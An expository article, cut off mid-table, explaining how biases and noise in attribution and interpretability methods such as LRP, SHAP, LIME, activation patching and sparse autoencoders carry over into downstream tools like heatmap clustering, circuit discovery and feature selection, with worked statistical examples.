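# How errors in explanation methods carry over into the interpretability tools built on them

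## Explanation methods and the tools built on them

Interpretability is the study of why machine-learning models behave as they do. Its basic instruments are explanation methods, which take a model, and usually one input, and return a statement about why the model gave its output. An attribution method is an explanation method that returns scores, one for each pixel, word or internal component. Applying an explanation method across a large dataset produces far more statements than anyone can read, so researchers have written programs, called downstream tools, that group, rank, label or search them. A downstream tool's base method is the explanation method that supplies its input. The explanation pipeline is the whole chain from the model to the conclusion a person draws.

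Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a prominent pipeline of this kind in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its trainer's reactions.) They studied an image classifier that recognised horses, cars and other objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For each horse picture, they computed a heatmap that scored pixels by how much they counted towards the answer "horse". A program called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) then shrank the heatmaps to a common size and grouped similar ones together, which produced four groups. The high scores fell on the horse and rider in one group, on wooden hurdles and other riding scenery in another, and on a source tag in the other two. The tag is a copyright watermark that appears in about a fifth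 of the horse pictures. The researchers concluded that the classifier recognised many horses by this watermark.

Editing the pictures showed that the classifier relied on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse images, the classifier's decision weakened considerably, while the output of a neural network that relied on the horse and rider hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". The heatmaps had put high scores on the tag, and the grouping had shown that this happened often, but neither established that the classifier would have answered differently without it. The grouping could not have corrected a faulty heatmap either, because heatmaps were its only input. The researchers used the heatmaps to choose what to edit, but the edits would be good evidence even if every heatmap had been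 wrong.

If a pipeline stops before any such edit, only its base explanation method supports its findings. SpRAy is still used where the edit is much harder to make. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), for example, applied it to heatmaps of brain scans.

### The base methods

Given an input $x$, a model assigns a score $f(x)$ to some answer. Each input feature $x_i$ might be a pixel, a word or a table column. The simplest attribution method is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes slightly. A single backward pass through a neural network gives the gradient for every feature. The gradient can be close to zero even for a feature that matters a great deal, if the score has already levelled off.

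Integrated gradients deals with this by comparing the input with a baseline $x'$, for instance an all-black image, and adding up the gradients along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, where $x'$ is a baseline that someone has to choose, and the choice can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the model $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives a score of ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the second feature receives 1 and the first receives 0. Both results are correct, because each explains how the same prediction differs from the output at its own baseline.

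Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind SpRAy, starts with the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output. Scores can be negative. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a heatmap from a smile classifier in which the mouth counts towards "not smiling" and a bold watermark in the corner counts against it.

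LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the model. LIME hides random parts of the input, records what the model does with each altered copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the scores. SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the $d$ features to an empty input one at a time, noting how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and averaging over every possible order $\pi$:

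$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(S_\pi)\big]$$

$S_\pi$ is the set of features that arrived before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so SHAP mostly relies on sampling or other approximations, except for models made of decision trees. SHAP also needs a definition of "absent". It can replace absent features with values from reference data regardless of the other features, or only with values that tend to occur alongside the features still present. These two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which they usually aren't in real data.

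So the choice of base method matters. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A tool that ranks features could therefore return quite a different list if its base method changed, even if the model stayed the same.

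The remaining base methods look inside the model, and researchers use them mostly on language models. Activation patching measures the causal effect of one internal component. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and "The Colosseum stands in the city of", and let $m$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt $x$, but replaces the activation $a_c$ of component $c$ with its value from the Colosseum prompt $x^*$. The causal score is the resulting change in $m$:

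$$\Delta_c=m\big(x;\,a_c\leftarrow a_c(x^*)\big)-m(x)$$

A large drop means the component carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Measuring the drop takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a fast but approximate gradient estimate, $\Delta_c\approx\big(a_c(x^*)-a_c(x)\big)\cdot\partial m/\partial a_c$.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in the activations at one place in a model and rewrites each as a short sum:

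$$a\approx b+\sum_i s_i\,d_i$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the learned features, which often number many thousands. The term $b$ is a constant offset, and the strengths $s_i$ are zero for nearly all features on any given input. In the standard version, training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Neither criterion depends on whether the model uses a feature or whether the feature means anything to a person. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that many features extracted this way may have no causal role or may be illusory.

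### The tools and what they stand on

A person has to inspect the groups that SpRAy finds. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automated part of this inspection by scoring how cleanly the groups separate and ranking the classes by how likely they are to contain a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not when the model is in use. Other tools build on other explanation methods.

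| Downstream tool | Base method | What it does with the base method's output | What a person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap clustering (SpRAy) | LRP | Groups similar heatmaps | A few apparent strategies of the classifier |
| Ranking of heatmap clusters (*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*) | LRP, then clustering | Scores how well the groups separate | A list of classes to check for shortcuts |
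| Feature selection | SHAP | Averages scores over many inputs and keeps the highest | A shortlist of input features |
| Circuit discovery | Activation or attribution patching | Keeps the components and connections with large effects | A circuit: a small part of the network said to carry out a behaviour |
| Attribution graphs | Sparse autoencoders or close relatives | Estimates how learned features influence one another on one prompt | A map from the prompt to the output |
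| Automatic labels | Sparse autoencoders | Gives a language model the texts that activate a learned feature most strongly | A short description of the feature |

Some of these tools use the output of others. The nodes of an attribution graph are learned features, which readers usually know by their automatic labels. A sentence such as "the model first identifies the country" can therefore depend on an autoencoder, an estimate of influence and a language model's description.

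Even a perfectly calculated SHAP score can be the wrong basis for feature selection. The score divides up the credit for a prediction that a particular model has made, while feature selection requires knowing which columns a new model would need to predict well. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the axioms behind Shapley values do not make them suitable for choosing a subset of features.

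### Four standards for an explanation

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The usual test is to delete or scramble the highest-scoring features and measure how much the model's performance falls.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the data, the random seed or the settings change in ways that should not matter. One formal version, for small changes to the input, requires the distance between two explanations to stay below a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs. In practice, raw gradients violate this requirement. A circuit-discovery tool would be unstable in the broader sense if it returned a different circuit for every new sample of prompts. Stability is easy to achieve on its own, since a method that drew the same heatmap for every picture would be perfectly stable.

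Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a human reader. It is the easiest of these standards to check and probably the most misleading. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, gives maps that look much the same after the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Little of what a reader finds convincing in such a map can therefore have come from what the model learned.

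An input feature is informative if, in the data, it is statistically dependent on the target (what the model is trained to predict), so that knowing the feature alone changes the odds of different target values. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines important features this way. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) turn this definition into a requirement for attribution methods, called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that depend on the target.

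An explanation can do well on the other standards and fail this one, as an example from Haufe and colleagues shows. Let $Y$ be the target and $X_2$ be noise unrelated to it. The model's inputs are $X_2$ and a contaminated measurement, $X_1=Y-X_2$. The best possible model adds the two, because $X_1+X_2=Y$. The gradient gives both features a score of 1. This explanation is faithful, since it matches the model's own formula, and stable, since it is the same for every input. It also passes the deletion test, because scrambling $X_2$ makes the predictions worse. Yet $X_2$ alone carries no information about $Y$. It is a suppressor, a feature the model uses only to cancel noise in another feature.

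In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age will probably find it reasonable and may conclude that older patients are more at risk, which is false in this example. Other explanation methods share this problem with the gradient. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores for a similar two-feature problem and found that most of the popular methods they studied gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

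### Errors in the model and errors in the explanation

Before anyone has edited any pictures, the heatmap's bright patch over the watermark could mean that the classifier really does use the watermark as a shortcut. If so, the explanation is right and the model is at fault, and the remedy is to clean the training data and retrain the model.

Alternatively, the classifier may ignore the watermark, and the attribution method may highlight it for another reason, such as its brightness or sharp edges. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports heatmaps that highlighted a watermark whether or not it had carried any information in training. If the classifier does ignore the watermark, it may be sound, and an engineer who retrains it would be fixing the wrong component.

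The watermark may instead be a suppressor. It covers part of the object, and the classifier uses the watermark's known shape to subtract it from the picture. The heatmap is then correct about the model, and the model works well. The analyst errs by taking a high score to mean that the watermark predicts the label, and trying to correct the model on that basis could make it less accurate. Haufe and colleagues attribute this error to confusing questions about the model's function with questions about the data it learned from. An attribution method that uses only the model lacks the information to answer questions about the data.

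The bright patch can look the same in all these cases, and a clustering program that receives only heatmaps will group them together. The opposite error is even harder to catch. If the classifier depends on the watermark but the attribution method doesn't highlight it, no group forms around it and the analyst has nothing to investigate.

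## How an error at one stage reaches the final result

An attribution method that highlights watermarks because of their sharp edges will do so in every picture that has one. The high scores fall in the same corner each time, so a clustering program finds a large and convincing group. Equally large mistakes in random places would differ from picture to picture and mostly fail to form a group. The effect of an error on a downstream tool therefore depends heavily on whether the error repeats.

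### From one score to a conclusion

Suppose a researcher wants the average effect $\mu_c$ of a component $c$ on a model's output, over some population of inputs. The component might be a patch of pixels, a table column or a part of a language model. For one input $x$, the base method returns

$$\hat s_c(x)=\mu_c+b_c+\varepsilon_c(x)$$

The bias $b_c$ is the same on every input. The noise $\varepsilon_c(x)$ varies between inputs and averages to zero. Part of this noise is error from the method, and part is real variation in how much the component matters on different inputs. The pipeline averages the scores over $n$ inputs and keeps the components that pass a threshold or rank near the top. A person then decides what those components mean.

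In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) describe circuit discovery in much the same way. They treat a component's score on one input as a random draw, the average over a dataset as an estimate, and the circuit as whatever the selection rule keeps. They analyze variance, and the term $b_c$ extends their analysis to methods that are consistently wrong.

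Errors can enter before anyone computes a score, because defining $\mu_c$ requires choosing the inputs, the way of removing a component and the measure of the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open, so two tests of faithfulness can measure different things. For example, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed a digit-recognition network by merging 512 hidden units into 256. He then swapped internal activations between images, made matching swaps in the original network, and counted how often the two networks gave the same answer. They agreed in 98% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are sound estimates, so error bars would not alert a researcher who measured one but needed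 the other, even though the result would be off by more than 40 percentage points.

The base method then passes on any noise in its own inputs. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, use a standard approximation for this:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e)\approx J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}$$

$\Sigma$ describes the noise in the input, and $J$ contains the slope of each explanation score with respect to each input feature. With one feature and one score, a slope of 3 multiplies the variance by 9. The researchers tested the formula with five attribution methods on two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for cars' fuel consumption. It predicted the effect of noise in the networks' final-layer weights well. Noise in the input had less regular effects. On the digits, the scores from gradient-based methods stayed just as scattered however small the noise became,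 until the researchers removed the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. On the fuel data, small amounts of noise did not change the plain gradient, because the network's slope is constant over small regions. This makes the gradient stable in those regions, but any bias in it also stays the same.

Averaging over inputs divides the variance by $n$ and does not change $b_c$, but there is an exception that matters for feature selection. Analysts often average the absolute values of SHAP scores so that positive and negative effects do not cancel. If a feature has no effect and its scores are pure noise with standard deviation 1, the average absolute score approaches about 0.8, rather than 0, as the number of inputs grows. For a feature with a steady effect of 1.0 and the same noise, it approaches about 1.17. Taking absolute values turns variance into bias, and here it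 shrinks the gap between the two features from 1.0 to less than 0.4.

People usually see the final result without error bars, and putting that result into words can add variation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that in automatic labelling, choices such as the text corpus and the labelling model together account for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's architecture does.

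### What more data can and cannot fix

Take two components, A and B, with true effects of 1.0 and 0.9. Each input adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The difference between the two averages then has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the chance that B comes out ahead is

$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

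where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that the method also underrates A by 0.2, so that A's scores centre on 0.8. The mean difference becomes −0.1, and the minus sign inside the formula becomes a plus.

| | Wrong order with 100 inputs | Wrong order with 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 24% | 1% |
| A underrated by 0.2 | 76% | 99% |

With the biased method, a larger dataset makes the wrong answer more likely and makes it look more certain. At 1,000 inputs, the 95% confidence interval for A is typically about 0.80 ± 0.06, which excludes the true value. The mean squared error of A's average is $0.2^2+1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. Bias and noise contribute equally at 25 inputs, and bias contributes more beyond that. However many inputs are used, the biased average remains less accurate than an unbiased average over 25 inputs.

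In survey research, an unrepresentative sample can make the final estimate wrong, and a larger sample can make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. By May 2021, the estimate from a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, while the estimate from a carefully drawn panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4. The researchers calculated that, for one month, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

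A tool that only ranks components can avoid some of this error, because bias affects a ranking only to the extent that it differs between candidates. If the method underrated both A and B by 0.2, the bias would cancel and the error rates would return to 24% and 1%. The same survey ranked US states by vaccine uptake poorly in March 2021, when its rank correlation with the official figures was 0.31. By May the correlation was 0.78, although the survey's overestimate had not shrunk.

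Statistical tests deal only with the noise. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a way to check whether the highest-scoring features really are the highest. They also estimate how many samples it takes to separate two features $i$ and $j$ at significance level $\alpha$:

$$n'=\left(\frac{Z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^{2}\left(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2\right)$$

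Here $\hat\phi$ is a feature's estimated score, $\tilde\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single sample, and $Z$ is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. For A and B, with a gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 770. Halving the gap would quadruple that number. In experiments on 30 loan applicants from a German credit dataset, the test could not confirm even the top SHAP feature for more than a quarter of them. The usual noise from SHAP's random sampling was enough to make the top rank uncertain.

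The guarantee assumes that the scores are unbiased. The biased method also has a gap of size 0.1, so the formula gives the same 770, and the test would tend to confirm that B matters more than A.

### How a threshold changes the structure

A threshold can remove an error or enlarge it, depending on how close the scores are to the threshold. If a component has a true effect of 1.0 and its average score has a standard error of 0.1, it will almost always clear a threshold of 0.5, even if the method underrates it by 0.2. The error then does not affect the result, because the tool reports only that the component is included.

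Near the threshold for including a component in a circuit, small differences in measurement can change which components are kept. Imagine 100 components whose true effects lie exactly on the threshold, measured by an unbiased method. Each would pass in about half of all samples of inputs. Two researchers with separate samples would each keep about 50, but only about 25 would appear in both circuits. Of the roughly 75 components that at least one researcher kept, two thirds would appear in only one circuit, even though the researchers' average measurements might differ only in the second decimal place.

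Circuits are especially vulnerable to errors from earlier stages because a circuit is a set of connected paths, and a path breaks if any link is dropped. If five links each have an independent 90% chance of being kept, the whole path survives only 59% of the time. Méloux and colleagues found that the scores for such links vary considerably between inputs, even when researchers compute each one exactly.

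Bias at the threshold is harder to notice. If the method scored all 100 borderline components 0.2 too low, with a standard error of 0.02, both researchers would drop all 100. Their circuits would match, and the result would look stable when the analysis was rerun on new samples.

### Agreement between tools with the same base

Researchers trust a finding more when two tools agree on it, which is justified if the tools' errors are independent. Suppose two tools each put A and B in the wrong order 24% of the time, independently. When they agree, their shared answer is correct about 91% of the time. If both tools read the same scores, however, they always agree, and their shared answer is correct 76% of the time, as often as one tool alone. This applies to SpRAy and the program that ranks its clusters, because both depend on the same LRP heatmaps.

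Two tools that use the same biased method share its bias $b$ even when they run on different samples. Their errors are $b+\bar\varepsilon_1$ and $b+\bar\varepsilon_2$, and subtracting one from the other removes $b$, so no comparison between the tools can reveal it. With 1,000 inputs each and A underrated by 0.2, the tools agree about 97% of the time, and they are almost always wrong when they do.

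Different base methods can share errors too, for example because they use the same gradients or fill in missing features in the same unrealistic way. Several papers defended new explanations based on attention (the weights with which a language model combines words) by showing that they correlated with a few established attribution methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) calls this "agreement as evaluation" and argues that practitioners should not grade methods this way. It found low agreement between attribution methods in general, particularly for Transformer models. The established methods were never known to be correct, so a high correlation with them could come from shared errors.

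*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods give similar results, and treats their consensus as a sanity check. This has a practical benefit, because an engineer's choice of attribution method then matters less. But the paper acknowledges that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable. Agreement is also weaker evidence that any of the methods is right when the model has been trained to produce it.

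Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement, because if two methods estimate the same quantity and give clearly different answers, at least one of them is wrong. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses this to separate a language model's own preferences for certain words or positions from those of the attribution method. If a preference came only from the model, every method would show it equally on that model. The methods differed, so at least some of them must have added preferences of their own. The paper measures a method's own bias as its average distance from the other methods, so it would not detect a bias common to all of them.

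### Lucky errors in a search

A tool that searches for the best of many candidates tends to select those whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose a researcher averages scores over 100 inputs for each of 1,000 components that have no effect, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. Each average has a standard error of 0.1, but the highest will typically be about 0.32, which would look highly significant if that component had been the only one studied.

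Asiaee points out that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic after such a scan, and recommends corrections. The simplest is to divide the permitted error probability, $\delta$, by the number of candidates. For scores between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of inputs $n$, the half-width of his basic interval is $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. Going from one candidate to 1,000 at an overall $\delta$ of 5% therefore widens the interval by a factor of only about 1.7. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good is also a kind of search, and it needs its own correction.

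Scoring the top-scoring component again on new inputs also removes the noise that happened to raise its score, but neither this nor more data removes bias. If the method's bias varies between components with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of the 1,000 inactive components will score about 0.65 even with unlimited data, and about the same on new inputs. A wide search with a biased method therefore partly selects the components whose scores the method inflates most, so a larger dictionary of candidates can make the top of the list worse.

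### An error budget for data attribution

Researchers can rarely say how much of a pipeline's error comes from each source, because they don't know the true scores. Trajectory-based data attribution is an exception. It estimates how individual training examples affected a model by following training step by step, and engineers use its scores to choose training data. The true effect of a training example is well defined as the change in the model's loss on a test example when researchers leave the training example out of one step and repeat the remaining steps. Measuring this takes a lot of compute.

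Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, carried out this retraining for samples of 50 to 200 training examples and compared the results with the usual estimate:

$$\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T,z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla\ell(\theta_{t^*},z^*)$$

The formula reads from right to left. The gradient for training example $z^*$ gives its effect on the model's parameters $\theta$ at step $t^*$. Each factor in the product carries that effect through one later step, using the learning rate $\eta_t$ (the step size) and the curvature $H_t$ of the loss. The gradient on the left converts the final shift in the parameters into a change in the test loss.

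The error can be divided into three levels. Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one. Algorithm error comes from approximations, mainly treating each step as linear. System error comes from rounding and from small random differences between runs on graphics processors. System error was small, and it also occurs in retraining.

The largest configuration error was a mismatched optimiser. The formula describes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but engineers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW, which needs about three times the memory and computation. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true effects for each formula, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

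| Model | Optimiser used in training | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | AdamW | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | SGD | 0.001 | 0.707 | 0.047 |
| GPT-2 | AdamW | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | AdamW | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | AdamW | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

For the digit classifier trained with SGD, the new formula is nearly useless and the old one works well. So the gains come from matching the formula to the training procedure rather than from a generally better formula. The correction also leaves a lot of error in some settings. The study's largest relative gain, sixfold, only raised a correlation from 0.015 to 0.090.

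Nearly all the remaining error came from the linear approximation. It grew with the learning rate, because the approximation is less accurate over larger steps, and with the number of training steps still to come, because each step adds error. Averaging over more test examples would not remove this error or the optimiser mismatch. Deng and colleagues found a way to estimate the size of the remaining error for each example without retraining. On the digit models, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size. An engineer could use it to identify which scores to distrust, but not whether those scores are too high or too low.

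The errors carried over into the choice of training data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B by drawing eight candidate examples at each step and keeping the four with the best scores. Replacing the SGD formula with the AdamW formula lowered the model's perplexity on test data (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 2.03 to 1.89. The AdamW formula also did better in the other settings they tried, but sometimes only slightly. With a lighter form of fine-tuning that kept 80% of the candidates, it lowered perplexity from 1.87 to 1.86. Ranking errors affect this kind of selection only when they change which examples are kept, so many ranking errors may have no effect, and the ranking matters less when more examples are kept. The experiments compared only attribution-based methods, so they don't show how much any of them improves on choosing examples at random.

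The engineer must also choose the horizon, which is how many steps ahead to estimate an example's effect. A longer horizon captures more of the effect but accumulates more approximation error. On the digit classifier, the best horizon among those tested was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. Although scores computed over the entire training run are the most complete in principle, they generally did no better than short-horizon scores. Deng and colleagues expect full-run scores to remain competitive when the learning rate is small or training is short. They tested no language model larger than Llama 3.2-1B, so the trade-off may differ in larger models.

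## Systematic errors in methods that score input features

Deng and colleagues got true scores by retraining, but researchers rarely have such scores for pixels, words or table columns. They therefore study the biases of attribution methods mostly in small examples, where they can work out the right answer from how the data was generated.

### Features that only cancel noise

Let the target $y$ be 1 or −1 equally often, and let $d$ be unrelated, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A model receives two columns:

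$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

A classifier that uses only the suppressor $x_2$ is right half the time, and one that uses only the sign of $x_1$ is right 69% of the time. The best model, which computes $x_1-x_2=y$ and is always right, gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$.

Wilming and colleagues extend this example to columns whose noise only partly overlaps. If the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best linear model satisfy

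$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

The ratio depends only on the noise. With the variances from their illustration, 0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, a correlation of 0.8 gives the suppressor slightly more weight than the informative column. The suppressor's relative weight grows without limit as $s_2$ approaches zero.

Attribution methods base their scores on these weights. In a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, and Haufe and colleagues report that LRP scores reduce to the weights too. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the squared error grows, gives 10 for $x_1$ and 8 for $x_2$ in the example above. The usual form of SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of $y+d$ and $x_2$ a score of $-d$, with mean absolute values of about 1.79 and 1.60.

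All these scores are faithful to the model, which subtracts $x_2$ and predicts badly without it. A tool that picks columns for a new model should keep $x_2$, provided it also keeps $x_1$. But suppose that $y$ is a disease, $x_1$ is a blood measurement, and $x_2$ is a laboratory temperature that disturbs the measurement. A researcher who ranks columns by these scores to find out what is linked to the disease would see the temperature just behind the blood measurement, but a follow-up study would find no link between the temperature and the disease.

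The harm can be greater in a fairness audit. Suppose $x_2$ is a protected attribute, such as age, that shifts the measurement $x_1$. The model's output equals $y$, so it is statistically independent of age, yet age gets a high score. Haufe and colleagues warn that a high score for a protected attribute may only mean that the model is removing variation related to that attribute. If the auditor deletes the age column in response and the engineer uses $x_1$ alone, the predictions become $y+d$, which depends on age.

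A direct experiment could also mislead the auditor. Editing the age column while leaving $x_1$ alone changes the output, but a real change in age would alter both columns and leave the output unchanged.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression as collider bias, an association that appears between two unrelated causes when an analyst holds fixed something they both affect. Here $y$ and $d$ both affect $x_1$. Among cases where $x_1=3$, those with $x_2=2$ must have $y=1$, and those with $x_2=4$ must have $y=-1$. So $x_2$ is informative about $y$ once $x_1$ is known, and a model with access to both columns will use it.

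One remedy replaces each weight with the covariance between its column and the model's output. This gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, the ranking the disease researcher wanted. It works because it uses the data as well as the model.

The statistical association property would rule out any credit for $x_2$ too, but it would also exclude features that matter only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 exactly when two independent, evenly balanced switches are in different positions. Neither switch alone is associated with the target, although together they determine it. A tool that required each feature to be associated with the target on its own would discard both. The rule suits a search for individually informative features, but it could miss interacting genes.

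### Placeholders for missing features

LIME and SHAP estimate what a model would predict without a given feature, but most models can't run on incomplete inputs. Programs usually replace the missing feature with something like a black patch, a special token or the column's average value. Such inputs may be absent from the model's training data, and its predictions on them can shift in a consistent direction. Researchers call this missingness bias.

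Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels "tumour". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier's answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

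Suppose a scan has 200 patches, one of which contains the tumour. Blacking out the tumour patch lowers the tumour score by 1, and blacking out any patch, whatever it contains, lowers the score by a further 0.02. SHAP then gives the tumour patch 1.02 and every other patch 0.02. Together, the 199 irrelevant patches receive 3.98, almost four times as much as the tumour patch. The ranking is still correct because every patch gets the same extra 0.02. In practice the extra amount varies, since masking a patch that was already black changes nothing, and this variation can push irrelevant patches up the ranking.

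In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image classifiers. Blacked-out pixels skewed the predictions towards unrelated classes and made it harder for the models to use the rest of the picture. They also found that LIME's explanations were inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that explanation methods create. LIME fits its linear formula to these probabilities.

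Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

$$\text{missingness bias}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{masked}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

$P$ is the share of predictions that go to each class, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares match. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time on clean inputs. A bias of 0.17 (with natural logarithms) would mean it gives one of them about 78% of the time on masked inputs.

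The MCal correction adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model. It replaces the list of raw class scores, $z$, with $Wz+b$. It fits the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ so that the prediction on a masked input matches the model's own prediction on the original. Fitting took at most five seconds in the paper's timed runs. The table gives the remaining bias for two of the eight medical datasets, averaged over different amounts of masking.

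| Correction | Chest X-rays | Breast cancer records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| A model with built-in support for missing inputs | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Retraining on masked inputs | 0.027 | 0.0057 |
| MCal, fitted separately for each amount of masking | 0.0088 | 0.00002 |

Built-in support for missing values made the bias on the breast cancer records worse, so an engineer can't assume that removing values is a safe way to explain a model just because the model accepts missing ones. Retraining did better than MCal on the brain scans. It also typically did better when MCal had to use a single correction for every amount of masking, so part of MCal's advantage comes from fitting many specialised corrections.

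The measure is easy to satisfy, because a model that ignored masked inputs and answered at random in the right proportions would have no missingness bias. The explanations provide better evidence. On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest did more to preserve the model's original confidence after the correction than before it. In the scans shown in the paper, LIME also assigned less importance to patches at the border, where relevant tissue is less likely.

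However, MCal is trained to restore the original answer even when the mask hides the tumour itself, although the tumour score should then fall. The resulting feature scores also describe the model and the correction together, which is a minor concern for someone who will use the corrected model but a larger one for someone auditing the original.

A tool that clusters LIME heatmaps could make this bias look like a strategy the classifier uses. If masking bright tissue always lowers the tumour score, the tool will group scans with bright tissue in the same place, suggesting that the classifier uses that location to detect tumours.

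### Duplicated features

Suppose a model computes $f=x_1$, and the table also contains $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model ignores. Both columns have a mean of zero. SHAP's two ways of filling in absent features have names: the marginal form ignores the features still present, and the conditional form takes them into account. For the same model and the same row, the two forms need these values:

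| Features present | Model output, marginal | Model output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | $x_1$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

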